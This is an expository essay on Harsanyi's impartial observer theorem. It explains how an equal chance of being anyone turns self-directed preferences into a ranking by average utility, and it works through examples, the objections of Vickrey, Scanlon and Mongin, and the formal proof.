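# Harsanyi's impartial observer: how uncertainty about who one is turns selfish preferences into impartial ones

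## The question Harsanyi asked and the ideas needed to follow it

The impartial observer theorem is an argument in welfare economics and moral philosophy for ranking social states by the average utility of the people in them. A social state is a full description of a society, including who earns what, who is ill, what the laws are, and what everybody wants. John Harsanyi (1920–2000), a Hungarian-born economist who shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics for his work on game theory, made the argument in the 1950s. He held that a person judges social states morally when she ranks them as she would if she had an equal chance of being each of the people in them. The person imagined in this position is the impartial observer, and Harsanyi held that, if rational, she would rank the states by average utility.

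Suppose a town of two people, Ann and Bob, must choose between two tax laws. Under the first, Ann keeps £90,000 a year and Bob keeps £20,000. Under the second, each keeps £50,000. If both care only about their own incomes, Ann prefers the first law and Bob the second, and neither is mistaken. Since neither ranking can serve for the whole town, it is not obvious how the town should rank the laws, and this is the problem behind Harsanyi's argument.

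Economists once answered such questions by adding up everyone's satisfaction under each law and choosing the law with the larger sum. By the middle of the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto's followers had persuaded most economists that nobody could measure satisfaction in the way this required, or compare one person's with another's. Abram Bergson proposed a looser notion, the social welfare function, which can be any mathematical rule for ranking social states that fits a person's own value judgments. Most economists accepted one restriction on it, that state X must rank above state Y if somebody prefers X to Y and nobody prefers Y to X. That restriction doesn't help Ann and Bob, because they disagree. Harsanyi (1955) pointed out in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that on Bergson's proposal everybody has their own social welfare function,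 and two people's functions match only so far as their values do, so the disagreement about tax laws becomes one about which welfare function to use.

### Harsanyi's answer

Harsanyi began by distinguishing two kinds of preference that one person can hold at once. Her subjective preferences are the ones she ordinarily acts on, and they reflect her own interests and attachments. Her ethical preferences are her judgments about what would be better from a social standpoint. The two can conflict. In a note to the 1955 paper, Harsanyi describes a man who morally disapproves of an unequal distribution of income that benefits him, but who still prefers it or even fights for it. Harsanyi thought such conduct regrettable but not contradictory. In the same way, Ann may want the first tax law for herself and judge the second to be better.

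Harsanyi (1953), in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*, suggested that a person can find out what her ethical preferences are by choosing between social states as if she did not know which place in them would be hers. In a passage that Mongin (2001) quotes in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, Harsanyi extends this ignorance to "the position of those near to his heart", since a chooser who knew where her children would end up could favour them. He then supposed that she has an equal chance of landing in each position, which makes each social state a gamble. She may be as selfish as she likes, and only has to ask which social state is the better gamble for her.

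Two years later he added a footnote that changed the experiment a good deal. The observer now has an equal chance of being put in each person's place, with that person's "subjective attitudes and tastes" as well as his income and social standing. If she dislikes strawberries but imagines being Bob, who loves them, she should value a strawberry as Bob would.

Given some assumptions about rational choice, the impartial observer ranks social states by what Harsanyi called the "arithmetical mean of the utilities of all individuals in the society" (quoted in West 2020, *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*).

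The 1953 paper was Harsanyi's first publication. He had left Hungary in 1950 and wrote it in Sydney while working in a factory by day and studying economics in the evenings. Theorists of risk had recently introduced a new kind of utility number. According to the encyclopedia entry *Harsanyi, John Charles*, commentators at the time commonly denied that this number had any significance for social welfare, and Harsanyi set out to refute them. His refutation took two pages and used no symbols.

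William Vickrey had sketched the same idea before Harsanyi, in one paragraph of a 1945 paper. Harsanyi apparently did not know of it, and Mongin credits the two men with independent discoveries. Vickrey imagined someone choosing which of several economies to join, with an equal chance of ending up in each member's position. But his chooser is ignorant only of her income and keeps her own tastes. Harsanyi's version departs from Vickrey's in a 1955 footnote, and he stated it more formally only in 1977. By then John Rawls had made famous a related device, the original position. In it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, parties who lack all knowledge of their personal characteristics agree on principles of justice.

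The impartial observer also has older precursors. Harsanyi referred to Adam Smith, whose *Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) is one of the main sources for the idea that moral judgment is the judgment of an impartial onlooker. In a 1958 paper, Harsanyi endorsed a version of Kant's demand that moral maxims be universal.

Harsanyi's social aggregation theorem is easy to confuse with the impartial observer argument, because it appears in the same 1955 paper and also arrives at a sum of utilities. The theorem involves no observer and no uncertainty about who anyone is. It assumes that each individual's preferences and the moral ranking are all rational in a certain technical sense, and that the moral ranking respects unanimity among the individuals. It follows that the moral ranking orders options by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

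### What utilitarians hold

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) divides classical utilitarianism into three claims. A person is well off to the extent that his or her life is pleasant or happy; the goodness of a state of affairs is the total of everyone's well-being in it; and the right action is whichever one brings about the most good. Leibniz was perhaps the first to formulate the doctrine, and Jeremy Bentham made it widely known. Harsanyi's argument concerns the second claim. It addresses why the good of a society should be a sum, rather than, say, the condition of its worst-off member or a sum reduced for inequality. John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all argued for utilitarianism, but on Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's reading they took the adding-up for granted. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk credit Harsanyi with the first compelling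 arguments on this point, and consider those arguments a strong candidate for the last century's most important contribution to ethical theory.

Total utilitarians rank social states by the sum of everyone's well-being, and average utilitarians rank them by that sum divided by the number of people. The two rankings can differ only when the states have different numbers of people. For a fixed population, the sum and the mean differ only by a constant factor, which Harsanyi treated as irrelevant.

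In Harsanyi's version, the quantity to be added or averaged is utility. By utility he meant a number defined by the then-new theory of risk, not one defined as an amount of pleasure.

### Utility numbers from gambles

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the theory in the 1940s, and the numbers are called vNM utilities after them. The theory is about preferences between gambles. A gamble (economists also say "lottery" or "prospect") is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure thing is a gamble with a single outcome. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed a short list of conditions, or axioms, that a person's preferences between gambles must meet for her to count as rational. The modern list usually has four.

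Completeness means that, given any two gambles, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she also finds A at least as good as C.

Under the independence axiom, someone who prefers A to B also prefers a mixture of A and C to a mixture of B and C, as long as C has the same probability in both. For example, someone who likes strawberries more than apples would rather toss a coin for a strawberry or a coconut than for an apple or a coconut. The coconut is equally likely either way, so it should make no difference.

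Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no probability can offset them. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C makes A likely enough to be better than B, and another makes C likely enough to be worse than B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms chooses as if she had attached a number to each outcome and always took the gamble with the higher expected number. For a gamble with outcomes o₁ to oₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the expected number is

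p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ),

where u(o) is the number for outcome o.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show where such numbers come from with a choice of fruit. Suppose Ann likes bananas best and coconuts least, with strawberries and apples in between. We assign the coconut the number 0 and the banana the number 1, then offer her a choice between a strawberry for certain and a gamble that yields a banana with probability p and otherwise a coconut. She takes the gamble when p is 1 and the strawberry when p is 0. She is indifferent between the two at some value of p in between, and continuity is the main assumption needed to guarantee that such a value exists. If that value is 0.7, then her utility for a strawberry is 0.7. Suppose the same procedure gives 0.4 for an apple.

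These numbers rank the fruit in Ann's order of preference, because a strawberry is worth a 70 per cent chance of a banana to her and an apple only a 40 per cent chance, and of two gambles between a banana and a coconut she prefers the one with the likelier banana. They also give the right value to new gambles, such as a fair coin toss for a strawberry or an apple. Independence allows her to replace each fruit with the gamble she finds equally good. She then has half of a 70 per cent chance of a banana plus half of a 40 per cent chance, which is 55 per cent in all, with a coconut otherwise. The utility of the coin toss is therefore 0.55, the average of 0.7 and 0.4, simply because of how probabilities multiply and add.

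The method also works for outcomes better or worse than the two endpoints. If Ann prefers grapes to bananas, she might find a sure banana exactly as good as an 80 per cent chance of grapes and a 20 per cent chance of a coconut. Then 0.8 times the utility of grapes must equal 1, so grapes have a utility of 1.25.

The choice of 0 for the coconut and 1 for the banana was arbitrary. If we multiply every number by 100 and add 20, the coconut becomes 20, the apple 60, the strawberry 90 and the banana 120. The order is the same, and the coin toss for a strawberry or an apple comes out at 75, again halfway between its two outcomes. Multiplying by any positive number and then adding any number gives a scale that describes Ann equally well. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, with different zeros and different-sized degrees, and neither is the true scale. It makes no sense to say that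 Ann likes strawberries 1.5 times as much as apples, because that ratio holds on the new scale (90 to 60) but not on the old one (0.7 to 0.4). Ratios of differences, however, are the same on both scales. The step from apple to strawberry is always three tenths of the step from coconut to banana. Economists call this kind of scale cardinal. On an ordinal scale, only the order has meaning.

The zero and unit of Bob's numbers can also be chosen freely, independently of Ann's. Harsanyi (1955) noted that even if Ann and Bob agreed about every gamble, their preferences would not fix each person's zero and unit, and so would leave open which of them was better off.

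A person can maximise expected utility without maximising expected money. Someone who takes £40 for certain over a coin toss for £100 or nothing gives up £10 on average but breaks no axiom. Her choice means only that her utility for £40 is more than halfway from her utility for nothing to her utility for £100. The axioms are standards of rational preference rather than a description of how people behave. Harsanyi, who used the economist Jacob Marschak's version of them, accepted that people depart from them, for instance because they love danger. In such cases he proposed using the preferences a person would show under ideal conditions, with perfect information and careful reasoning.

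### Not knowing who one is

Ann does not know what will happen with the coin, whereas Harsanyi's observer may know everything that happens and still not know which person she is. In the late 1970s, philosophers worked out how to describe this second kind of ignorance.

In "The Problem of the Essential Indexical" (1979), John Perry describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack and tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each lap. Then Perry realised that he himself was the shopper, and he stopped and rearranged his sack. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he changed his behaviour only when he formed a belief that he could express only with the word "I".

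In "Attitudes *De Dicto* and *De Se*" (1979), David Lewis described a case in which someone doesn't know who he is, even though he is missing no ordinary fact. Two gods inhabit one world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna; the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each god knows every truth about the world as a whole, including that it contains exactly these two gods on these two mountains, yet neither knows which of the two he is. A sceptic might say that Perry was just missing an ordinary fact, such as what the torn sack's owner looked like, but that can't explain the gods' ignorance. Uncertainty of this sort, about who, where or when one is, is called self-locating uncertainty.

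Philosophers use centred worlds to represent it. A possible world is a complete way things might be. A centred world is a possible world together with a marked individual and a time, and it stands for "this is the world and this is me, now". The gods' situation involves one possible world and two centred worlds, one centred on the manna-thrower and the other on the thunderbolt-thrower. Each god knows which world is actual but not which of the two individuals he is. The definition includes a time because people can also be unsure what time it is. In Perry's example, a professor knows that a meeting starts at noon but sits in his office until he realises that it is noon now.

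Preferences can have the same structure. Suppose that one of the gods would rather be the thrower of manna. He wants to have the property of throwing manna. This is not a wish for a different world, since this world contains a manna-thrower whichever god he is. Lewis therefore took the objects of such attitudes to be properties, which a person believes or wishes herself to have. A self-directed preference is a preference of this kind about what happens to oneself, whoever one is. It can rank two centred worlds differently even when the possible world is the same in both.

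Harsanyi wrote a quarter of a century before Perry and Lewis and spoke only of not knowing one's position, but their vocabulary suits his observer. She could have a complete description of the town under the first tax law, including Ann's income of £90,000, Bob's income of £20,000 and what each of them likes to eat, and still not know which income is hers. If she is selfish, that is what she most wants to know.

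## How not knowing who one is makes a selfish preference impartial

The observer's complete description of the town under the first tax law picks out a single possible world, but it fits two centred worlds, one centred on Ann and the other on Bob. (A centre also includes a time, but she is comparing whole lives, so she can ignore times for now.) Since she has no idea whether she is Ann or Bob, she divides her credence, or degree of confidence, evenly between the two centred worlds.

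Her preference is purely self-directed. She wants a high income for herself, whoever she is, and doesn't care what anybody else earns. If u stands for her vNM utility, the first law is worth

½u(£90,000) + ½u(£20,000)

to her, and the second is worth u(£50,000). In a social state x with n people, where u(x, i) is the utility she attaches to having person i's place in x, the expectation is

(1/n)[u(x, 1) + u(x, 2) + … + u(x, n)].

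Ann knows that she occupies Ann's place, so the first law is worth u(£90,000) to her. Bob knows that he occupies the other place, so it is worth u(£20,000) to him. If they have the same utility for money, they disagree about the laws only because they know they occupy different places. If each instead gives the two places equal credence, both value the first law at ½u(£90,000) + ½u(£20,000). That value would stay the same if Ann and Bob swapped incomes. So with equal credence, all choosers with the same preferences rank the laws alike, although none of them cares about anyone else.

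Ann and Bob could agree without giving the two places equal credence. If both gave a credence of three quarters to being in the higher earner's place, they would still rank the laws the same way, but they would give that place three times as much weight as the other. Whether ignorance justifies equal credences is a separate question.

The method depends on the preference being self-directed. Suppose Ann wants the person called Ann to be rich. If she forgets who she is, she will still favour the first law, because she still knows that it makes Ann rich. Likewise, a mother who wants Bob in particular to do well will still favour Bob. Ignorance makes a wish impartial only if the wish is about "me" or "my son" and the person doesn't know whom those words refer to.

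A case in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* shows that people's preferences can depend on who they think they are. A well-off shopper is queuing for free groceries, and only one prize remains for her and a woman in the next queue. She thinks it would be better for the woman to get it, since the woman probably needs it more. Then she discovers that the woman is herself, seen in a mirror. Her winning and the woman's winning are the same event, but she ranked the woman's winning higher because she didn't think of that winner as herself. Her preference was generous, but selfish preferences can depend on the same thing.

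### Vickrey's version

The simplest complete example comes from the economist William Vickrey. In *Measuring Marginal Utility By Reactions To Risk*, Vickrey (1945) proposed using people's choices under risk to measure marginal utility, which is the extra utility a person gets from a little more income. In one paragraph, he applied the same utilities to the choice of an economy. In 1960 he recast the chooser as a prospective immigrant comparing communities without knowing what income he would have in any of them. In both versions, each person cares only about his or her own income, and all have the same tastes and the same attitude to risk.

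Suppose three such people face a choice between two policies. Policy A gives them utilities of 9, 4 and 2, and policy B gives each of them 6. The first person, knowing who she is, prefers A because it gives her 9 instead of 6. If she doesn't know her place, A offers her an equal chance of 9, 4 or 2, with an expected utility of 5, so she prefers the certain 6 under B. The other two would also prefer B if they didn't know their places. The first person is still as selfish as before, and her preference changes only because she no longer knows that she would get the 9 under A.

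In this example the ignorant choosers prefer the more equal option, which is also better for the majority, but they need not. If A gave the first person 15 instead of 9, its average would rise to 7 and every ignorant chooser would prefer A to B, even though two of the three people would be worse off under A.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that everybody is alike. Mongin points out that Vickrey's formula follows almost trivially from that assumption, and cites the economist Prasanta Pattanaik's 1968 objection that people differ in their attitudes to risk. Suppose, in the example of the two tax laws, that Ann's utility is proportional to her income, while Bob's is the square root of his. If neither knows which income will be theirs, Ann compares an average of £55,000 under the first law with £50,000 under the second, and prefers the first. For Bob, the first law offers an even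 chance of a utility of 300 or about 141, which averages about 221, and the second offers about 224 for certain, so he prefers the second. They are equally ignorant of their positions but still disagree, so the preferred law again depends on who is choosing.

Mongin also doubts that someone who keeps her own preferences is impartial enough to make a moral judgment. An opera lover who imagines herself in every resident's place in a town, but keeps her love of opera, will approve of a lavish opera house that all the residents hate. Mongin suggests that Vickrey could overlook this problem because of a special feature of his case. If everyone has the same utility function and each extra pound adds less utility than the one before, an equal division of a fixed total is best whatever the exact function is, so it hardly seems to matter whose preferences the observer uses. Harsanyi's remedy was to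 have the observer take on each person's tastes as well as their place.

### Two meanings of "I might be Bob"

When the observer says "I might be Bob", she may mean that she is already one of the two people in the town and doesn't know which. Lewis's two gods are in this position. Who she is has already been settled, and she only lacks information about it. She may also mean that she had a chance of being born as Bob, as if people had drawn lots for their lives beforehand. Harsanyi's phrase "put in the place of" fits a birth lottery at least as well as ignorance.

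A birth lottery is much harder to make sense of. It requires that Ann could have had the whole of Bob's life, and Bob the whole of hers, with everything else as it is. The town would still contain a high earner with the memories, looks and upbringing that Ann actually has, and a low earner with Bob's, and only which individual was which would differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on haecceitism defines it as the view that some complete possibilities differ only in this way. Haecceitism seems to require bare identities, meaning that something apart from all of Ann's qualities makes her the person she is. *Haecceitism, Chance, and Counterfactuals*, by Kment, defines anti-haecceitists as those who think that the qualitative facts settle all the facts about particular individuals. If they are right, fixing the qualities of everyone in town leaves nothing for a birth lottery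 to decide.

In 1986 Lewis proposed a way to keep such possibilities without bare identities. His slogan was "Possibilities are not always possible worlds". Russell (2013), in *Possible Worlds and the Objective World*, explains it with a universe in which everything is wiped out after 14 billion years and then the same events happen again. A person there could be living in the first round of events or the second. These look like two different possibilities, though the complete story of the universe is the same in both.

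Lewis's solution relies on counterparts. On his theory, a person could have been a taxi driver if some possible world contains a taxi driver who is her counterpart, which roughly means that the driver resembles her in the right respects. In the universe that repeats itself, she has a counterpart in each of the two runs, so a single world supplies two possibilities for her. The same could hold in the town. If Bob is enough like Ann to count as her counterpart, then this world supplies the possibility of her being Bob, without any need for a second world or bare identity.

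Several philosophers find this too easy. Fara (2009), in *Dear Haecceitism*, argues that it has serious and fairly obvious problems. Russell sets out two related complaints, one from Kment and one from Brad Skow. Kment's starts from the fact that theories of chance normally assign chances to sets of possible worlds. If there are chances about which individual is which, Lewis must assign them to choices of counterparts instead. Those choices would then play the role of possible worlds, and it would be odd not to call them that. A birth lottery consists of such chances, so the complaint applies to it directly. Skow thinks the issue is whether things could have been different in this way, and that it doesn't matter whether the alternative is called a world. Russell defends a distinction between worlds and possibilities, but on different grounds from Lewis's.

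The impartial observer argument requires only that the observer not know who she is. Someone who thinks it is nonsense to say that Ann could have been Bob can still accept that a resident with amnesia might not know whether she is Ann or Bob. The observer also doesn't have to match the people in the town under one law with the same people under the other. She averages over the places under each law and compares the two results.

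A birth lottery would give the same averages as ignorance, but it would also give Ann a reply if Bob complained about his £20,000. She could tell him that he had the same chance as she did of getting the larger income. She can't say this if the observer is merely ignorant, because nobody drew lots.

### Why Ann should care what the observer prefers

Ann knows who she is. She can agree that she would choose the second law if she didn't know, and still ask why that should matter to her, since the observer's preference is as selfish as her own and rests on less information.

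A 2014 post on Econlib, an economics website, objects that agreements people actually made have some moral force, but those they would have made if they had been ignorant of obvious facts about themselves have none. In response to the possible reply that some facts about people's circumstances are morally objectionable grounds for a choice, the post argues that one must first decide which circumstances are objectionable, and that egalitarians and libertarians already disagree about that before they imagine being ignorant. One reader commented that the duty to keep agreements itself needs a justification, and that choice in ignorance can supply it, since people are better off if agreements are enforceable, whichever ones they turn out to want.

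The point about agreements is a weaker objection to Harsanyi than to social contract theories, because his observer is one person forming a preference and makes no agreement with anybody. Mongin distinguishes this kind of thought experiment from imagined histories in which people leave a state of nature by contract, and thinks Harsanyi probably recognised the difference. But Ann can ask the same question about a hypothetical preference.

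The philosopher T. M. Scanlon located the difficulty more exactly in "Contractualism and Utilitarianism", an essay in Sen and Williams's (1982) collection *Utilitarianism and beyond*. Scanlon holds that moral principles are those that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement. He divides the argument he associates with Harsanyi into three stages. It starts from the idea that moral principles must be impartially acceptable, moves to choosing them without knowing one's position, and ends with a rational choice by someone who has an equal chance of being anyone.

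Scanlon thinks one can legitimately get from the first stage to the others, but not in a way that helps utilitarians. Suppose everyone has reason to accept a certain principle. Then Ann has reason to accept it whoever she is, and she can know this without knowing who she is. This would be true whether or not she had an equal chance of being anyone. She can accept the principle in ignorance because everyone has reason to accept it. Harsanyi argues in the opposite direction. He begins with the gamble a self-interested person would take and concludes that the result is acceptable to everyone. Scanlon argues that this seems plausible only because readers shift from one of these ideas to the other without noticing.

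To show that they differ, Scanlon imagines a principle with the highest average utility, under which a few people, whom he calls the Losers, do extremely badly. Suppose, for example, that in a population of a thousand, principle E gives everyone a utility of 50, while principle A gives 999 people 51 and one person 0. The average under A is about 50.95, so a self-interested chooser with an equal chance of being anyone prefers A. Her choice isn't reckless, because vNM utilities already take account of how much she would mind ending up with 0. But the Loser never took that gamble, and she can object that under E she would have 50 and nobody else would lose more than 1. Scanlon thinks this complaint is reasonable and that the higher average doesn't answer it.

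He does not conclude that the worst-off person must always win. Her complaint gets weaker as her position under A improves, or as her gain from E shrinks relative to what others would have to give up. He compares one individual's gains and losses with another's but leaves open how the number of people affected should count. This is a considerable gap, since a utilitarian will say that 999 small gains must matter at some point. He also thinks that Rawls makes the same mistake as Harsanyi by deriving principles of justice from what a self-interested person would choose without knowing who they are.

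Harsanyi's defenders can reply that the observer's ignorance and selfishness only model a moral standpoint. Someone who knew who she was and cared equally about everybody could reach the same ranking by adding up the same utilities. Harsanyi was describing what makes a preference moral, and he allowed that people often act on their other preferences. He never claimed that Ann's selfish interests give her a reason to follow the observer. On this account, when Ann asks why the ranking should bind her, she is asking why she should be moral, which the thought experiment was not meant to answer.

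Scanlon accepts part of this, because people tend to take a principle's benefits to themselves more seriously than its costs to others, and he thinks that imagining oneself ignorant is a useful corrective. He says the same of Rawls's remark about designing a society in which one's enemy will assign one's place. But for Scanlon these exercises help people judge whether everyone could reasonably accept a principle, and they don't replace that question with one about self-interest. If ignorance is only a model, Harsanyi's defenders still have to show that it is a good model of impartiality. Mongin raises a similar problem. Being impartial means disregarding what is irrelevant, and Vickrey and Harsanyi treat this as the same thing as not knowing it. The two are different, since a judge can know that she dislikes the defendant and still disregard that fact.

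Thomas, in *The Veil of Ignorance Revisited*, also finds that it has generally been unclear how to formulate the principle and whether it can be plausibly justified. He shows that a precise version of it is equivalent to three axioms taken together, so someone could accept it because they accept the axioms. He also comes close to deriving a utilitarian rule by replacing expected utility theory with two conditions. These are roughly that an option is better if it gives everyone better prospects, and that it makes no difference who ends up in which place.

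The three-person example shows roughly how conditions like these can replace the ignorance. Suppose the three people draw lots for policy A's utilities of 9, 4 and 2. Each has an expected utility of 5 and prefers the certain 6 under B, so B is better than the draw. If it doesn't matter who gets the 9, the draw seems exactly as good as A itself, so B is better than A. All three people know who they are throughout. Equating the draw with A is the doubtful step, and it matters most when A gives 15, 4 and 2. All three would then prefer the draw to B. But if drawing lots is fairer than giving the 15 to the first person, A without a draw could still be worse than B, and the other two would have the same complaint as Scanlon's Losers.

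## The derivation of average utility from the lottery over persons

Vickrey's ignorant choosers disagree when their tastes differ, as Ann and Bob did about the two tax laws. In Harsanyi's mature version, both consider the same gamble, an even chance of living on Ann's income with Ann's tastes or on Bob's income with Bob's tastes.

To value this gamble, the observer must put Ann's utilities and Bob's on one scale, because the zero and unit of each person's own scale are arbitrary. In *Rational Behaviour and Bargaining Equilibrium in Games and Social Situations*, Harsanyi (1977) used the observer's own scale, built from her preferences about being one person rather than another. Mongin thought the book's formal argument left out an assumption, and in 2001 he rebuilt the argument with every premise stated.

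### Being Ann in one state or Bob in another

An extended alternative is a pair (x, j), which stands for being person j in social state x. With two laws and two people, the town has four pairs. The pairs (first law, Ann) and (first law, Bob) involve the same possible world and differ only in who the observer is, so an extended alternative is much like a centred world without a specified time. Extended preferences are preferences between these pairs. For example, someone might prefer being Bob under the second law to being Ann under the first, or prefer being Ann to being Bob under the same law. Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and other theorists of collective choice developed the notion independently of Harsanyi.

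The observer also has preferences between gambles over these pairs. Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, separate two kinds of chance in such gambles. An identity lottery determines which person the observer will be. It is imaginary, and only she faces it. An outcome lottery determines what happens in the world, and the people in the world really face it. If a law's effect on incomes depends on the harvest, Ann and Bob face an outcome lottery, and an observer who doesn't know whether she is Ann or Bob also faces an identity lottery. For a state x in a society of n people, the equal-chance identity lottery L(x) gives each of the pairs (x, 1), (x, 2), …, (x, n) a probability of 1/n.

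### The premises

In Mongin's reconstruction, every member of the society has three sets of preferences: ordinary preferences between social states, extended preferences, and moral preferences between social states. Anyone can take up the moral standpoint, so Ann and Bob each count as an observer. The argument needs four premises:

- Rationality: each observer's extended preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
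- Equal Chance: an observer morally prefers x to y exactly when she would rather face L(x) than L(y).
- Acceptance: an observer prefers being j in x to being j in y exactly when j prefers x to y. The same holds when x and y are outcome lotteries.
- Uniformity: all observers have the same extended preferences.

Acceptance, which Mongin calls Consideration of Others, is a moral stipulation, not a truth of logic. Harsanyi defended it in 1977 by arguing that an observer should treat each "individual's own personal preferences as the basic criterion" of how well off that individual would be. Acceptance also restricts which preferences Ann and Bob can have. If the observer satisfies the axioms and shares Bob's preferences whenever she is certain to be Bob, then Bob's preferences between outcome lotteries must satisfy the axioms too. If his love of danger leads him to violate independence, no observer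 can satisfy both the axioms and Acceptance unless she uses the preferences he would have under ideal conditions.

### The proof

By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, an observer who satisfies the axioms has a utility function v over extended alternatives, and she values any gamble over them at its expected utility. The lottery L(x) has n equally likely results, so its value, W(x), is

W(x) = (1/n)[v(x, 1) + v(x, 2) + … + v(x, n)].

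Equal Chance implies that x is morally better than y for this observer exactly when W(x) is greater than W(y). She already ranks states by an average of her own utilities, but nothing so far connects these to anyone else's utilities.

Acceptance makes the connection. Consider only those gambles in which the observer is certain to be Ann and just the outcome is uncertain. The observer ranks them by v, Ann ranks them by her own vNM utility u, and by Acceptance the two rankings are the same. Two vNM scales for the same preferences can differ only in their zero and their unit, so

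v(x, Ann) = a × u(x) + b,

where a is positive and neither a nor b depends on x.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove this step with an example about fruit. Ann's utilities in the earlier example were 0 for a coconut, 0.4 for an apple, 0.7 for a strawberry and 1 for a banana. Suppose the observer's utility is 0.9 for being Ann with a banana and 0.3 for being Ann with a coconut. Ann finds an apple exactly as good as a 40 per cent chance of a banana and a 60 per cent chance of a coconut, so the observer must agree when she supposes that she is Ann. The observer's utility for being Ann with an apple is therefore 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.54. By the same reasoning, her utility for being Ann with a strawberry is 0.72. Both figures equal Ann's own utility times 0.6, plus 0.3. Once the observer has assigned utilities to two of Ann's outcomes, Ann's preferences over gambles determine the observer's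 utilities for all the others.

The same reasoning applies to everyone, with a different a and b for each person. Substituting into the formula for W gives

W(x) = (1/n)[a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x)] + (1/n)[b₁ + … + bₙ].

The second part is the same for every social state, so it cancels when the observer compares two states. By Uniformity, one function v serves for all observers, so they all use the same a's. And since the unit of each person's scale is arbitrary, we can choose new units that already include the a's. In those units,

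W(x) = (1/n)[u₁(x) + … + uₙ(x)],

which is average utility.

The constants cancel only because the same people exist in every state. If Bob existed in x but not in y, his constant would affect only the average for x. In *Individual Utilities and Utilitarian Ethics*, Harsanyi took the number of people as given, except in the problem of optimum population.

### An example with Ann and Bob

Suppose Ann prefers x and Bob prefers y. Ann's utility is 1 in x and 0 in y on her own scale, and Bob's utility is 0 in x and 1 in y on his. The matching numbers don't show that Ann and Bob have the same amount at stake.

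Suppose that the observer scales Ann's utilities by 2 and Bob's by 3. Then x scores (2 × 1 + 3 × 0)/2, which is 1, and y scores (2 × 0 + 3 × 1)/2, which is 1.5, so y is morally better. If the observer also adds 5 to all of Ann's scaled utilities and subtracts 1 from all of Bob's, the scores rise to 3 and 3.5, and y is still better by 0.5.

The 2 and the 3 come from the observer's extended preferences. On her scale, having x instead of y would be worth 2 if she were Ann, and having y instead of x would be worth 3 if she were Bob. She would be indifferent between the two states if she had a 60 per cent chance of being Ann and a 40 per cent chance of being Bob, since 0.6 × 2 equals 0.4 × 3. No one could infer the ratio of 2 to 3 from Ann's and Bob's own choices, because each of them chooses only between outcomes for themselves.

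### What fails without each premise

The averaging comes from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Suppose an observer keeps the other three premises and the same numbers, but judges each equal-chance lottery by the worst place in it. If the constants are zero, x and y tie, since each leaves somebody at 0. If the constants are 5 for Ann and −1 for Bob, the worst place is −1 in x and 2 in y, so she prefers y. If they are −4 for Ann and 0 for Bob, the worst place is −2 in x and −4 in y, so she prefers x. The constants change her ranking because it depends on whether Ann or Bob is worse off, whereas Harsanyi's observer needs to compare only the sizes of their gains and losses.

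The independence axiom must also cover gambles that mix identity lotteries with outcome lotteries. Grant and colleagues weaken this requirement. In their version, individuals satisfy independence for the outcome lotteries they face, and the observer satisfies it for the identity lotteries she faces. With equal chances, she then values an outcome lottery at

(1/n)[φ₁(U₁) + … + φₙ(Uₙ)],

where U₁ is the first person's expected utility, and each φ is an increasing function that need not be a straight line. This leaves room for rankings that Harsanyi's premises exclude. Suppose a coin toss will decide between x and y, so that Ann and Bob each have an expected utility of 0.5. On Harsanyi's premises the toss scores 1.25, halfway between 1 and 1.5. Now let the observer take the square root of each person's expected utility before multiplying Ann's by 2 and Bob's by 3. The states x and y still score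 1 and 1.5, but the toss scores about 1.77, so she would rather toss the coin than have either state for certain. Someone who thinks it fairer to toss a coin than simply to give Bob his way may want to allow this preference.

Without Equal Chance, an observer's extended preferences would show which lives she would like to have but imply nothing about which state is morally better. If she based her moral preferences on unequal chances, she would arrive at a weighted average. With a 70 per cent chance of being Ann, for example, she would score x at 1.4 and y at 0.9.

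Mongin proves a version of the theorem in which each observer has her own probabilities of being each person. He infers these probabilities from her preferences between lotteries that state the chances of being each person and her preferences between social states with no stated chances. Suppose an observer is indifferent between x and y when she has a stated 60 per cent chance of being Ann and a 40 per cent chance of being Bob. This shows that, on her utility scale, the difference between x and y is two-thirds as large for Ann as for Bob. If she is also indifferent between x and y when no chances are stated, she must think it 60 per cent likely that she is Ann. Her moral ranking is then an average of people's utilities weighted by these probabilities.

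The weights in this version have a definite meaning because nobody can rescale Bob's utilities without rescaling Ann's as well. In Harsanyi's version, the weights are equal only after a choice of units. In the example's original units, the same ranking is represented by a weight of 1 on Ann's utility and 1.5 on Bob's.

Without Acceptance, the observer still ranks states by an average, but the values she averages need not depend on what people want. An observer who thinks Bob foolish to want y might set the value of being Bob at 3 in x and 0 in y. She would then score x at 2.5 and y at 0 without breaking any other premise. She resembles the opera lover who approves of an opera house that every resident hates.

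Acceptance also needs to cover outcome lotteries. In Mongin's basic statement of the theorem, it covers only social states that are certain, so the observer must rank the states as Bob does but may choose the differences in utility between them. Suppose Bob finds a third state, z, as good as an even chance of x or y. His vNM utility for z is 0.5, halfway between his utilities for x and y. An observer who values being Bob at 0 in x and 3 in y could still value being Bob in z at 2.9. Mongin takes the observer's numbers as Bob's utility function, which is legitimate because any numbers in the right order represent a ranking of certain states. But then the theorem shows only that the average of some set of utility functions for the people matches the moral ranking. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (Weymark 1991) lets the alternatives be lotteries and so obtains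 vNM utilities, which may or may not measure anyone's welfare.

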